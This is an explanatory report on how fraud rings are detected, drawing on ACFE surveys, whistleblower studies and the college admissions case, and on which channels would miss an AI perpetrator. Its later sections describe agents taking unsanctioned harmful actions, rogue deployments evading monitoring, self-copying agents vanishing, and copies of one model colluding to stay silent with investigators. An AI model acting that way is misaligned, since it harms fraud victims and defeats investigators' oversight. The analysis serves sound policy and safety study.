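# How fraud rings are caught, and which detection channels would miss an AI perpetrator

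## What a fraud investigation needs, and what an AI perpetrator is

Fraud is taking money or property by deception. Fraud rings commit a good deal of it. In a ring, several people divide the work of deceiving victims, collecting the money and moving it. Fraud makes up more than 40% of all crime in the United Kingdom, according to *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026), a paper from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

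When investigators break up a fraud ring, it is often because a member talked, bought a car he could not explain, or turned up in person to collect a parcel. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. They can now do some of a ring's work, but they do not buy cars or other things for themselves. This raises the question of how much of fraud detection depends on the perpetrator being human.

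### How a ring divides its work

A hypothetical fraud ring has four members. The caller phones a retired teacher, poses as her bank's security department and persuades her to move $9,000 into a "safe" account. The account belongs to a student who answered an online advertisement for a payments assistant. He is a money mule, a person who receives and passes on stolen money, knowingly or not. He keeps $300 and sends the other $8,700 to a launderer, who runs it through a company that exists only on paper. The organiser chose the targets, wrote the caller's script and set everyone's share, but has never spoken to the teacher or the student.

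Real rings can have more layers. *Illicit Financial Flows from Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2023), a report by FATF, INTERPOL and the Egmont Group of national financial intelligence units, outlines a ring with senior members who take no active part, directors who plan the fraud and agree the percentages, "herders" who recruit the mules and "catchers" who lure the victims. The members of many such rings have never communicated in person.

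Fraud rings divide up the work partly because specialists get better at their jobs. Doing so also protects the people at the top. Skidmore (2024), in *Organized Fraud*, an issue paper for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, points out that dividing the tasks spreads the culpability and the risk of detection, and that the members a ring exploits are often the most exposed to the police. In the invented ring, that member is the student, whose name is on the account. Investigators therefore tend to start with the lowest members and work upward, and at every step they need something that connects one person to the next. But each extra member also adds a risk for the ring, because that person knows something about it.

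### The four needs of an investigation

An investigation needs a first sign that something is wrong, then attribution, then proof that stands up in court, and finally a way to stop the scheme or recover the money.

The first sign might come from the teacher, who rings her bank, or from the bank's own software, which flags $9,000 arriving in a student account and leaving within the hour. FATF names two main sources for detecting the laundering of money from online fraud: reports from victims, and the suspicious transaction reports that banks and similar firms must file with the authorities when a transaction looks criminal. (The American term is suspicious activity report.) How quickly victims realise they have been defrauded varies widely. A company that has paid a forged invoice finds out when the real supplier asks for its money, while the victim of a fake romance may take far longer.

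A single report rarely exposes a fraud ring. The teacher thinks she dealt with one dishonest caller, and analysts can identify the organisation behind the call only by comparing her complaint with hundreds of others. Chile's financial intelligence unit received more than 1,500 suspicious transaction reports about one online trading fraud in 2021 and 2022. Its analysts searched the reports for recurring phrases and grouped them by place. According to FATF, investigators used those groups to discover that people were withdrawing the money from cash machines and handing it to someone higher in the ring.

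Attribution means establishing who committed a fraud, not just that one took place. The teacher knows only a voice and an account number. Investigators can trace the account number to the student, who can give them a username on a messaging app, but they may well be unable to trace the fraud any further.

Besides identifying the right people, prosecutors have to show what each defendant did and, for most fraud offences, what he knew or intended. The student may have believed he had a job. Skidmore describes some such recruits who have no idea what they are part of, others who take the money without asking many questions, and others who come to take part knowingly. Their bank statements would look the same in every case, but the messages on their phones would probably differ.

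A scheme can be stopped by arrests, but also by closing accounts, taking down a website or freezing the money before it moves again. These other measures do not require identifying the perpetrator. A bank can freeze an account without knowing who controls it, though instant payments leave it very little time to do so. The revised standards that FATF describes require countries to set up rapid ways of suspending payments and freezing funds, so that the proceeds of online fraud do not leave the country. A scheme can therefore end with nobody identified, which is a poor result against a human ring that can start again the next week but may sometimes be the only possible result against software.

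The teacher's complaint supplies the first sign and almost nothing else. In real cases, too, some sources of evidence contribute much more than others. FinCEN, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, published summaries of the cases that agencies nominated for its 2018 awards. One began when a bank told Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, about a man who appeared to have compromised thousands of payment cards with skimmers, devices that copy cards at cash machines. Senders used the cards to pay for money transfers to Jordan and other countries. They gave false names, but the recipients used their real identities to collect the money. Agents used the recipients' names, physical surveillance and other techniques to identify the people ordering the transfers.

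Then they searched the main suspect's home and storage unit. They found cash, moulds of particular banks' card readers, more than 2,000 fraudulent cards and, on his computer, the details of over 50,000 more. He went to prison for seven years, and the court ordered him to repay over $1 million. The bank's tip pointed at a suspect but could hardly have convicted him by itself. The computer held far better evidence, and without the tip the agents would have had no reason to look for it. (The awards honour cases in which banks' reports were useful, so the collection probably makes financial records look more decisive than they are across fraud as a whole.)

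### The detection channels

A detection channel is a way for evidence of fraud to reach someone who can act on it. Six such channels, along with victims' complaints, cover most of what happens after someone first suspects fraud.

Informants give investigators information about others, often in return for money or leniency. FATF reports that a shopkeeper in the Philippines handled 83 transactions for a man running online romance frauds, believing that her work for him was legitimate. She later helped the police trap him.

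Cooperating defendants are people facing charges who give evidence against accomplices, hoping for a lighter sentence. They know the scheme from the inside, but they can be unreliable. FinCEN describes a Texas attorney who admitted conspiring to launder about $600 million and agreed to record calls and meetings with his co-conspirators. He then told them about the investigators and kept committing crimes. Agents had to pause the case for safety reasons and resumed it only after financial records showed another $2.1 million involving him.

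Lifestyle spending means purchases that a suspect's lawful income cannot explain. Skidmore notes that some fraudsters display their wealth publicly and become local celebrities for it, and investigators can see those displays too.

Physical surveillance means watching people, vehicles and places to learn who meets whom and who collects what.

Money trails are records of payments, such as bank statements, suspicious activity reports and company accounts. They also include the blockchain's public record of cryptocurrency transfers, which investigators trace to a point where they can identify an owner.

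Seized devices are the phones and computers that police take in a search. They hold messages, contact lists and files that their owners mostly wrote without expecting them to be used in court.

Victims' complaints often start a case, but many victims never complain because they feel ashamed, have lost too little to bother, or do not know they were cheated. According to figures Skidmore cites, only 17% of the frauds that the British public experienced in the year to March 2017 reached the police.

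### Three kinds of AI perpetrator

If software replaces some or all of the four people, what investigators have left to work with depends mainly on how far removed the nearest responsible human is from the fraud.

An AI-assisted criminal is a human offender who uses AI agents for work that accomplices would otherwise do. In the invented ring, the organiser stays but agents make the calls and keep the accounts, which removes three people who might have talked. The organiser still has an address, a legal name and a wish to spend the money. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers both a user who directs a team of agents to commit a crime and an anonymous user whose intentions nobody knows. Anonymity makes attribution harder, but there is still a person to find, and much of what investigators already do still applies.

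An unauthorised agent takes harmful steps that nobody asked for while running on the systems of an identifiable company or user. Krook gives the example of a user who sets a lawful goal and an agent that commits a crime while pursuing it. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an actual case, in which agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In such cases there is no criminal for investigators to follow home, but there is an operator with servers, billing records and automatic logs of what the agent did, which sometimes include its written reasoning.

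The difficulty with an unauthorised agent comes later, at proof. An AI system has no legal personhood, and on Krook's reading of the law it cannot have a guilty mind, while the user and the developer may not have foreseen what it would do. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses the term "liability gap" for the growing difficulty of blaming a user, owner or programmer for an agent's act. The gap is more in responsibility than in detection, because investigators could know which system took the money and whose servers it ran on, and still have nobody to charge.

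An ownerless AI runs on computers that no responsible person or company controls, so investigators have nobody to question or ask for its logs. How likely such a system is to last is a separate question. The evaluation group METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 to see whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months, so the finding may soon be out of date. A rogue deployment inside a company's own data centre is still an unauthorised agent, because the company can in principle find it and switch it off. It becomes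 ownerless only if it gets onto machines that no responsible person or company controls.

Knowing the owner does not always settle which AI acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant copies itself seventeen times and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The agents that probed the nearby networks no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection. The story isn't evidence of how often this would happen, but the mechanism is plausible because software can copy itself and disappear in a way that a caller or a courier cannot. The paper uses the term "thin" identification for tying each AI action to a human principal,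 and compares it with the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Fraud investigators would want at least that much, but an ownerless AI may have no principal to find.

All three kinds of perpetrator could also hire people. Krook argues that agents can already recruit human "taskers" through freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, or through RentAHuman, a site built for the purpose. One advertisement, for example, was for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. That shows the arrangement can work technically, but it is little evidence about crime. Still, a hired courier would bring an identifiable person and possible witness back into the scheme, and police could watch and question him. Like the student, he could describe the messages he received and the payment, but not much else.

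### The test for each case

This report sorts detection channels by the signal investigators read, who or what gave it off, which human trait produced it, and whether software would give it off too.

Fraud investigations rely most on five traits of human perpetrators. They have bodies, which must be somewhere that cameras and detectives can see them. They have appetites, so they spend stolen money on things like watches and holidays. They fear prison, so prosecutors can bargain with them. They have relationships, which leave former partners and resentful colleagues who know what they did. They also have legal identities, which banks ask for before opening an account.

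Fear of prison is the most debatable trait. Arbel and colleagues think the law could deter AI systems directly by taking away the money and computing power they need for their goals. They may be right, but a cooperating defendant is useful because he knows his accomplices and will trade that knowledge for a shorter sentence. An AI system that responds to penalties would not necessarily testify.

Some signals owe nothing to the perpetrator's humanity. The teacher complains because her money is gone, and she would complain whatever had phoned her. The card-skimming case contains signals of both sorts:

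| Signal | Who or what gave it off | Human trait behind it | Would software give it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of compromised cards | The fraud itself | None | Yes |
| Real names on the money transfers | The recipients | Legal identity | Only if people collected the money for it |
| Movements under surveillance | The people ordering the transfers | A body | No, but anyone it hired would |
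| Moulds and cards in a storage unit | The main suspect | A body, working with physical tools | Only if people handled the equipment for it |
| Card details on a computer | The suspect's files | None | Yes, if investigators can find the computer |

The three kinds of perpetrator differ on the condition in the last row. An AI-assisted criminal may keep the computer at home, where investigators can get to it with a search warrant. An unauthorised agent has an operator who holds its records and can open them the same afternoon. If the AI has no owner, investigators could spend most of the investigation finding the machine it runs on.

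## How 2,402 workplace frauds first came to light

The card-skimming case began with a bank's tip, but one case cannot show how frauds usually come to light. The broadest figures are for occupational fraud, which people commit against the organisations they work for. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, first published a study of it in 1996. The fourteenth edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000.

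Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. An AI perpetrator would escape much of what now exposes workplace fraud if those employees mostly noticed something odd about a colleague, but far less if they mostly noticed something odd about the paperwork.

### How ACFE collected the cases

Between July and September 2025, certified fraud examiners around the world filled in an online survey. Each described the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024, then answered questions about the perpetrator, the victim and the method. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. A case qualified only if the investigation was over and the examiner was reasonably sure who the perpetrators were.

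These are investigators' biggest recent cases, not a random sample of frauds. The United States and Canada supplied 43% of them. Internal auditors made up 22% of the respondents, which may inflate the share of frauds that internal audit discovered. Still, the respondents had worked on these cases themselves, so their answers are better evidence than general impressions of how fraud happens.

### What gave the frauds away

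ACFE reports how each fraud first came to light and how long it had typically been running by then. (Another 5% of cases came to light in ways that fit none of these categories.)

| First detection | Share of cases | Median months before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
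| Accident | 4% | 12 |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |
| Notice from the police | 2% | 24 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 |

Audits, management review, document checks, reconciliation and automated monitoring all mostly involve checking an organisation's records. Together they account for 43% of the cases, the same share as tips. An auditor who compares an invoice with a delivery note will find the same mismatch whether a person or a program wrote the invoice, so most of this detection should work against software too. Confession is the only method in the table that clearly requires a human culprit, and it was rarely how a fraud was first discovered.

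Detection took seven months with automated monitoring, twelve with tips and twenty-four with the police, but these times are weak evidence for ranking the methods. The police usually bring news of a fraud only when everyone inside the organisation has missed it, so those cases are bound to be old. Monitoring software catches the frauds that leave a pattern somebody thought to look for. The numbers of cases are also small, with only 50 from automated monitoring and 32 from police notices in ACFE's table of losses by detection method.

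Frauds were also shorter where the victim already monitored its data proactively, lasting a median of nine months, compared with sixteen where it did not. But 58% of victims with at least 100 employees had such monitoring, against 17% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also far more likely to have hotlines, internal auditors and surprise audits. Those other controls probably account for some of the seven-month difference.

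### Tips from colleagues and tips from outsiders

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. With competitors added, outsiders supplied 34%. Multiplying by the share of cases that began with a tip gives each group's share of all cases:

- employees' tips: 0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 0.24, or 24% of cases
- outsiders' tips: 0.43 × 0.34 ≈ 0.15, or 15% of cases

These two figures can overlap because respondents could name more than one source, so the shares of tips add up to 110%. Anonymous sources accounted for 14% of tips, or about 6% of all cases, and some of them were presumably employees.

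The outsiders' 15% depends little on the culprit being human. Customers complain when money goes missing, as the teacher did, and users of AI agents have exposed some of the agents' misbehaviour in much the same way.

Employees' tips are harder to classify. Suppose a purchasing clerk at a factory invents a supplier and approves its invoices. One colleague reports him because he has a new car and never lets anyone else cover his desk. Another reports an invoice for 400 pallets that nobody in the warehouse has seen. If an AI agent committed the same fraud, the first colleague would have nothing to report, but the second could still report the missing pallets.

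Employees might report a fraud because of a colleague's behavior or because of a document, and ACFE's figures don't show how often each led to a tip. Examiners said that 39% of perpetrators had lived beyond their means and that 39% of the frauds involved forged physical documents. Tips from employees exposed about 24% of cases, or 30% if every anonymous tip came from an employee. That is roughly the largest share of cases that could lose their first sign if the perpetrator were software, which has no colleagues to watch it. The true share is probably well below that, because the maximum assumes that no employee ever reported a document.

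A tip about the invoice could still expose a perpetrator that wasn't human, but it would have to come from a human witness somewhere in the process, such as the colleague in the warehouse. If software ordered the pallets, recorded their arrival and paid the bill, perhaps nobody would notice they were missing until an auditor counted the stock.

Accomplices, unlike colleagues, know about the fraud from the start. In ACFE's cases, 51% of the frauds had one perpetrator, 18% had two and 31% had three or more. The median duration was twelve months for all three sizes, whereas one would expect larger groups' frauds to end sooner if accomplices often gave the scheme away. The median loss rose from $55,000 for a lone perpetrator to $324,000 for three or more.

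ACFE suggests that groups cause their employers larger losses partly because they are better at getting around controls. Requiring one person to place an order and another to approve it doesn't prevent fraud if both are involved. That advantage could offset the greater risk of a leak, so the equal durations are not proof that accomplices keep quiet. A criminal who used AI agents as accomplices might get the advantage without the risk, provided the agents held the separate approvals.

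### What a study of caught fraudsters leaves out

ACFE included only cases in which the examiner had identified the culprit, which can skew the sample toward frauds that are easier to solve. Suppose 50 of 100 frauds have a human witness and the other 50 leave only records. If investigators solve 40 of the frauds with a witness and 10 of the others, a survey of solved cases would show witnesses in 80% of them, although only half of all the frauds had one.

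Nobody knows whether the real imbalance is anything like that, but the missing cases matter more for AI than for most questions people use this study to answer. An investigator who knew money was gone but never found out who or what took it had no case to submit, and a theft by an ownerless AI might well look like that. ACFE also defines occupational fraud as the use of one's occupation for personal enrichment, so it could not have counted a program as the perpetrator even if an examiner had caught one.

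The same problem affects the warning signs. Examiners reported at least one behavioural red flag, such as financial difficulties or an unusually close association with a vendor, for 84% of perpetrators. But they answered after learning who was guilty, and ACFE has no comparable figure for honest employees, many of whom also have financial difficulties.

Of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud, 71% had fraud awareness training and 29% did not. ACFE concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit such a tip, but it doesn't account for how common training was. Because 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, about two-thirds of the tips would come from trained workplaces even if the training had no effect.

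Workplace fraud also differs from most of the cases that follow, which involve outside rings. An employer can search its own accounts and question its staff, which the teacher could not do. Banks supplied only 3% of the tips in ACFE's cases, or about 1% of first detections, though their reports are a main source for online fraud. Of the three kinds of AI perpetrator, an unauthorised agent inside a company is the closest to ACFE's fraudsters, because the company holds the records and staff may see what the agent produces.

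### Who exposes fraud at large companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, instead used lawsuits to trace who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder class actions, which accuse a company of misleading its investors, and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. To weed out frivolous suits, they dropped cases that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case, and a research assistant and at least one of the three researchers coded each case independently.

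Dyck and colleagues looked for whoever set events in motion, who was not always the person the press later called the whistleblower. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the press gave that title to Sherron Watkins, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, the media 13% and industry regulators 13%. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, only 7%. Employees exposed the largest share, as in ACFE's study, though a smaller one than they did there. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that some employees may have secretly tipped off the person who got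 the credit.

Most of the others on that list found fraud without watching the culprits. Short sellers and auditors study accounts, and regulators come across fraud while checking something else. Their work would not change much if software had falsified the figures.

Whether employees speak up depends heavily on what they stand to gain. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can collect between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Employees who speak up also risk retaliation. Of the cases with a named employee, 82% involved a claim that the whistleblower was fired, forced to resign or given significantly different responsibilities. Reporting an AI agent might be easier because it doesn't mean accusing a coworker, although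 the manager who brought the agent in may still take the report as an accusation.

Later work has raised doubts about data of this kind. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2017), in *Proxies and databases in financial misconduct research*, checked four popular databases against 1,243 case histories of regulatory enforcement and found that a study's results can depend on which database it uses. According to Karpoff's summary, one of the four is the Stanford collection of class actions that supplied the 216 cases. High settlements may also not be a reliable sign of merit in suits that follow a particular bad event, according to an analysis on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), a Columbia Law School site. Both doubts concern which cases count as fraud rather than who exposed them. Dyck and colleagues call the frauds "alleged" because the companies settled before any verdict.

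### How much nobody exposes

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), the same three researchers, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, tried to measure the frauds that stay hidden. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed companies had been its clients. They had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched among them for similar frauds. The researchers compared 353 of these former clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003.

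The calculation needs two assumptions: that the two groups had been equally fraudulent beforehand, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. Then

chance of detection in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients.

For instance, if 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former clients were found to have committed fraud, the chance of detection would be one in three. The actual estimates ranged from 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed to 0.52 for SEC actions over accounting or auditing. The best estimate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.33 gives roughly 10% of large companies committing securities fraud in any year, including fraud that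 is never detected.

The scrutiny probably missed some frauds, in which case more than two-thirds normally stay hidden. If Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies, the estimate would be too high. The researchers tested for this with eight measures covering 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of it. They also repeated the comparison for frauds exposed between 2004 and 2006 and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

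The one-third figure is still less reliable than it looks, because it pools only 21 auditor-detected frauds with 168 restatements, which correct published accounts and need not involve fraud. The total also depends heavily on how fraud is defined. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* estimates that 41% of companies commit accounting violations each year, about four times the figure for securities fraud. *Fraud Power Laws*, a later accounting paper, cites estimates that between 10% and 22% of firms misreport annually.

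Companies also know about a lot of misconduct that never becomes public. In *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, Soltes (2019) examined the confidential records of several large multinationals and found an average of more than two substantiated cases per firm per week. Enforcement data would suggest about one per firm every four years and four months, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. That is over 400 internal cases for each public one, although the internal records cover many kinds of misconduct besides fraud.

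Even among the large frauds in ACFE's study, victims referred only 54% to law enforcement, down from 69% in the 2008 edition. Of the victims that didn't refer their case, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. A company whose own AI agent had taken the money might well have the same fear.

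## The college admissions fraud: an informant and a cooperating ringleader

A fraud involving many people can run for years without any of them reporting it. In ACFE's cases, frauds with three or more perpetrators typically lasted as long as those with one. The American college admissions fraud, which federal agents investigated as Operation Varsity Blues, began around 2011 and involved dozens of parents, coaches and exam officials. The FBI learned of it only in April 2018, from a man it was investigating for something else. Within eleven months, the organiser had recorded calls with his clients and prosecutors had charged 50 people.

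### What Rick Singer sold

William "Rick" Singer ran a college counselling business in Newport Beach, California, and a charity that he used to disguise the payments. FBI agent Laura Smith described the two halves of his fraud in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*.

Parents paid Singer between $15,000 and $75,000 per test to arrange for someone to cheat on their child's college entrance exam. He told them to get the child extra time, if necessary by having the child claim a learning disability, and then to move the exam to one of two test centres where he had bribed an administrator. An accomplice either sat the exam in the student's place, supplied the answers, or corrected the student's answers afterwards.

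Singer called the other half the "side door". Universities set aside some places for athletes their coaches want to recruit (about 158 places at Georgetown). Singer bribed coaches to give these places to his clients' children, some of whom did not play the sport. Parents paid him about $25 million for this between 2011 and 2018, and the payments looked like charitable donations.

Unlike the retired teacher, the victims of this scheme would not notice a loss. The universities did not know they had given places to fake athletes, and many of the students did not know that anyone had cheated on their exams. Many of the bribes appeared in the charity's bank records, but no investigator had a reason to ask for those records.

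### From a stock fraud to a Yale coach

In March 2018, agents searched the Los Angeles home of Morrie Tobin, a financial executive. They suspected him of a pump-and-dump, in which fraudsters talk up the price of shares they secretly control and then sell them to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The bizarre story of the L.A. dad* (2019), Tobin flew to Boston in early April to ask prosecutors for leniency. Over several days of interviews, he told them about the stock fraud and said he was also paying Rudy Meredith, the women's soccer coach at Yale, to get his daughter into the university.

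Prosecutors had Tobin arrange a meeting with Meredith on 12 April, in a Boston hotel room where the FBI had hidden video cameras. The two men agreed on a $450,000 bribe, and Tobin handed over $2,000 in cash. Days later the FBI wired Meredith another $4,000 from an account it controlled. During the meeting Meredith mentioned Rick Singer, whose name the agents had never heard.

At that point, Meredith thought he was talking to a customer. He began cooperating later that month, and agents listened in on a phone call between him and Singer about three weeks after the wire transfer. Within weeks, a judge allowed them to tap Singer's phones. On 15 June they heard Singer explain both services to Gordon Caplan, a New York lawyer, and say that he had arranged 761 side doors.

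No public evidence supports a number that large. The recording proves that Singer made the claim, but he was selling something at the time.

### Singer's recordings and his obstruction

Agents confronted Singer in late September 2018, and he agreed to let them record his calls. He then secretly warned several of the people they were investigating. The government soon found out and charged him with obstruction of justice, and he pleaded guilty. He also apparently deleted text messages he had exchanged with parents, although the government says it told him not to.

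He still went back to work for the investigators. In late October they had him phone parents with a false story that the tax authorities were auditing his charity. He told one mother that he would not admit she had paid $15,000 for someone to take her son's test, and that she should say the money was for underserved children. The investigators designed the calls to show what the parents knew, because a bank record of a $15,000 payment to a charity looks the same whether the parent thought it was a donation or a bribe.

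On 2 October, Singer wrote a note on his phone about a "loud and abrasive call with agents". According to the note, the agents wanted him to "tell a fib" by describing the money as payments, when he had told his clients it was a donation to a university programme. A prosecutor saw the note that month, but the government did not give it to the defence until February 2020. Several parents then asked the court to dismiss the charges.

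Judge Nathaniel Gorton (2020), in *United States of America v. Sidoo et al*, called the delay "irresponsible and misguided" but let the case go ahead. He accepted sworn statements from two agents and a prosecutor that nobody had told Singer to lie. He also noted that when Singer wrote the note, Singer was not yet cooperating fully and had made recorded calls to only one of the parents in that case. The law allows agents to coach a cooperating witness and invent a cover story. Gorton left the jury to decide whether the calls showed that parents knew they were paying bribes.

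Like the Texas attorney in FinCEN's example, Singer cooperated and obstructed at the same time. Investigators could still use him because, according to Smith's affidavit, they could check what he told them against emails, documents, other witnesses and wiretaps, some of which dated from before he knew anyone was listening.

### Charges, sentences and reversals

Prosecutors had charged 50 people by March 2019, including 33 parents. The total eventually reached 55, of whom 53 had been convicted by January 2023, according to the IRS's *Architect of nationwide college admissions scheme sentenced to more than three years* (2023). Of the other two, one received a presidential pardon and the other made a deferred prosecution agreement.

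Prosecutors wanted Singer to serve six years in prison, according to WHYY's *Rick Singer, head of the Varsity Blues college admissions bribery scandal* (2023). The Day's *Rick Singer, at center of college admission scandal, faces sentencing* reported that his lawyers asked for three years of probation, including 12 months of home detention. The judge gave him three and a half years in prison and ordered him to repay more than $10 million to the tax authorities. Courthouse News reported that Mark Riddell, who took exams for Singer's clients and began cooperating in February 2019, got four months.

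Laura Janke, a former soccer coach at the University of Southern California (USC), agreed to cooperate a month after her arrest. She testified at two trials, and juries convicted all three defendants, according to the Daily Trojan's *Former USC coaches, parents implicated in Varsity Blues scandal sentenced*. Most of those convictions were later overturned at least in part.

Two of the three were fathers, Gamal Abdelaziz and John Wilson. In 2023 the First Circuit, in *United States v. Abdelaziz*, overturned all their convictions except Wilson's for filing a false tax return. The court rejected one of the government's fraud theories as legally invalid and held that the trial judge was wrong to instruct the jury that admissions places are property. It also found that prosecutors had not proved that either father joined one large conspiracy among Singer and his clients. Singer could connect every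 parent to himself, but a father who bought a place for his own child had not necessarily agreed to anything with the other parents.

The third was Jovan Vavic, USC's water polo coach, whom prosecutors accused of taking more than $200,000 in bribes. A jury convicted him in April 2022. That September the trial judge ordered a new trial because she found some evidence unreliable and part of the prosecutors' closing argument mistaken, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-USC water polo coach gets new trial in college admissions scandal* (2022). In 2025 an appeals court reinstated his conviction for conspiring to commit bribery, Nate Raymond reported for Reuters.

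Law360's *USA v. Singer* reports that in July 2025 a judge allowed Singer to advise college applicants again, provided that his new venture's website carries a notice about the case.

### When confessing is the better move

Tobin, Meredith and Singer all cooperated only after investigators had evidence against them. A simple game shows why that makes such a difference. Suppose the police suspect a broker and a coach of bribery and question them separately. They can already prove a minor offence against both but need a confession to prove the bribery. The prison terms here are invented:

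| | Coach stays silent | Coach confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Broker stays silent | 1 year each | Broker 6 years, coach 0 |
| Broker confesses | Broker 0, coach 6 years | 4 years each |

If the coach stays silent, the broker serves no time by confessing and one year by keeping quiet. If the coach confesses, the broker serves four years by confessing and six by keeping quiet. Confessing is better for the broker in both cases, and the coach is in the same position. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both confess and serve four years each, although each would have served only one if both had kept quiet.

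The result depends on the police having something to start with. If they can prove nothing, two silent suspects go free, while a lone confessor has to admit to a crime and might serve a year for it. Silence is then the better choice for a broker who trusts the coach. Let *p* be the chance, in the broker's estimation, that the coach will confess:

- expected years if the broker stays silent: 6*p*
- expected years if the broker confesses: 1 × (1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 1 + 3*p*

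Confessing is better when 6*p* is greater than 1 + 3*p*, or when *p* is above one-third. For seven years Singer's clients and coaches had little reason to put *p* anywhere near that high, because nobody was asking them questions. Some of them even knew about each other. Smith's affidavit describes one father who knew that another had bought a fraudulent exam score and had kept it from his son.

Prosecutors can increase the pressure by rewarding speed. If the first person to confess gets one year and the second gets five, a broker who expects the coach to talk can avoid four years in prison by confessing first. The broker then has to worry about when the coach will confess, as well as whether he will.

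Tobin had an easier decision than the broker. He faced roughly eight to ten years under the sentencing guidelines for the stock fraud, and he could seek a shorter sentence by informing on someone who had no part in it. Prosecutors agreed to recommend the low end of that range in return for his help. They did not charge him in the admissions case, although one prosecutor told a court that Tobin had paid bribes.

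The game leaves out loyalty, shame and fear of reprisals, which all favour silence. It also assumes that the suspects trust prosecutors to keep their side of the bargain, and American sentencing law gives prosecutors considerable control over whether they do.

### How federal courts reward assistance

A federal judge starts from a table that gives a range of months in prison for a typical case, based on 43 levels of seriousness and six categories of criminal history. The judge then considers reasons to go above or below that range, including "substantial assistance" to the authorities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*, a November 2025 amendment cut the sentencing process from three steps to two, but assistance can still lower the range.

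Under section 5K1.1 of the guidelines, a cooperator normally gets the reduction only if prosecutors request it. Bradley's *Formulating and Presenting Effective Sentencing Arguments When Representing Cooperators* (2021), an article for defence lawyers, says that most prosecutors, some judges and too many defence lawyers think only the government can judge what a cooperator's help was worth. It argues that defence lawyers should gather their own evidence of the help's value.

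Prosecutors also wait to request a reduced sentence until the defendant has done what he promised. Tim Leissner, a former Goldman Sachs banker, cooperated for nearly seven years over the fraud at 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. The U.S. Department of Justice's *US v Leissner Sentencing Letter* (2025) told the judge that the department would ask for a reduction at his sentencing, provided he had kept to his agreement until then. He had spoken openly about his crimes and his personal life, even as both became public in court. A cooperator who lies partway through can lose the whole reward, which gives him a reason to keep telling the truth, though Singer's conduct shows that this incentive doesn't always work.

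Federal courts reported 66,662 cases to the Sentencing Commission in the 2025 fiscal year. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Theft, Property Destruction & Fraud* counts 4,804 of them as involving those offences, 13% more than in 2021. The Federal Docket's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data* puts the rate of assistance at 8.6% across 47,894 federal sentences of all kinds, or about 4,100 people. More than a third of those sentences were for immigration offences, and many such offenders have no accomplices to inform on, so the rate among members of fraud rings could well be higher. The figure also excludes help that people give without meaning to, as Meredith did when he first named Singer.

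### Why copies of an AI system might stay silent

Suppose the broker and the coach are two copies of one AI model. Prison doesn't matter to them, but the numbers in the table could stand for some other loss, such as days without the computers they need for their goal. If the copies share that goal, each cares about the total loss, not which copy bears it.

The two copies' combined penalty is 2 if both stay silent, 6 if one confesses and 8 if both do. Whatever the other copy does, staying silent lowers the total, from 6 to 2 if the other stays silent and from 8 to 6 if it confesses. The bargain that makes two self-interested humans confess therefore gives two copies with a common goal a reason to stay silent.

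Real copies may not share a goal, since their operator can give them different instructions. A model trained to be honest could also answer an investigator's questions without being offered a bargain, which would make it a worse accomplice than a human. But an organiser can delete an agent after it has done its work, so that it cannot become an informant as Meredith did.

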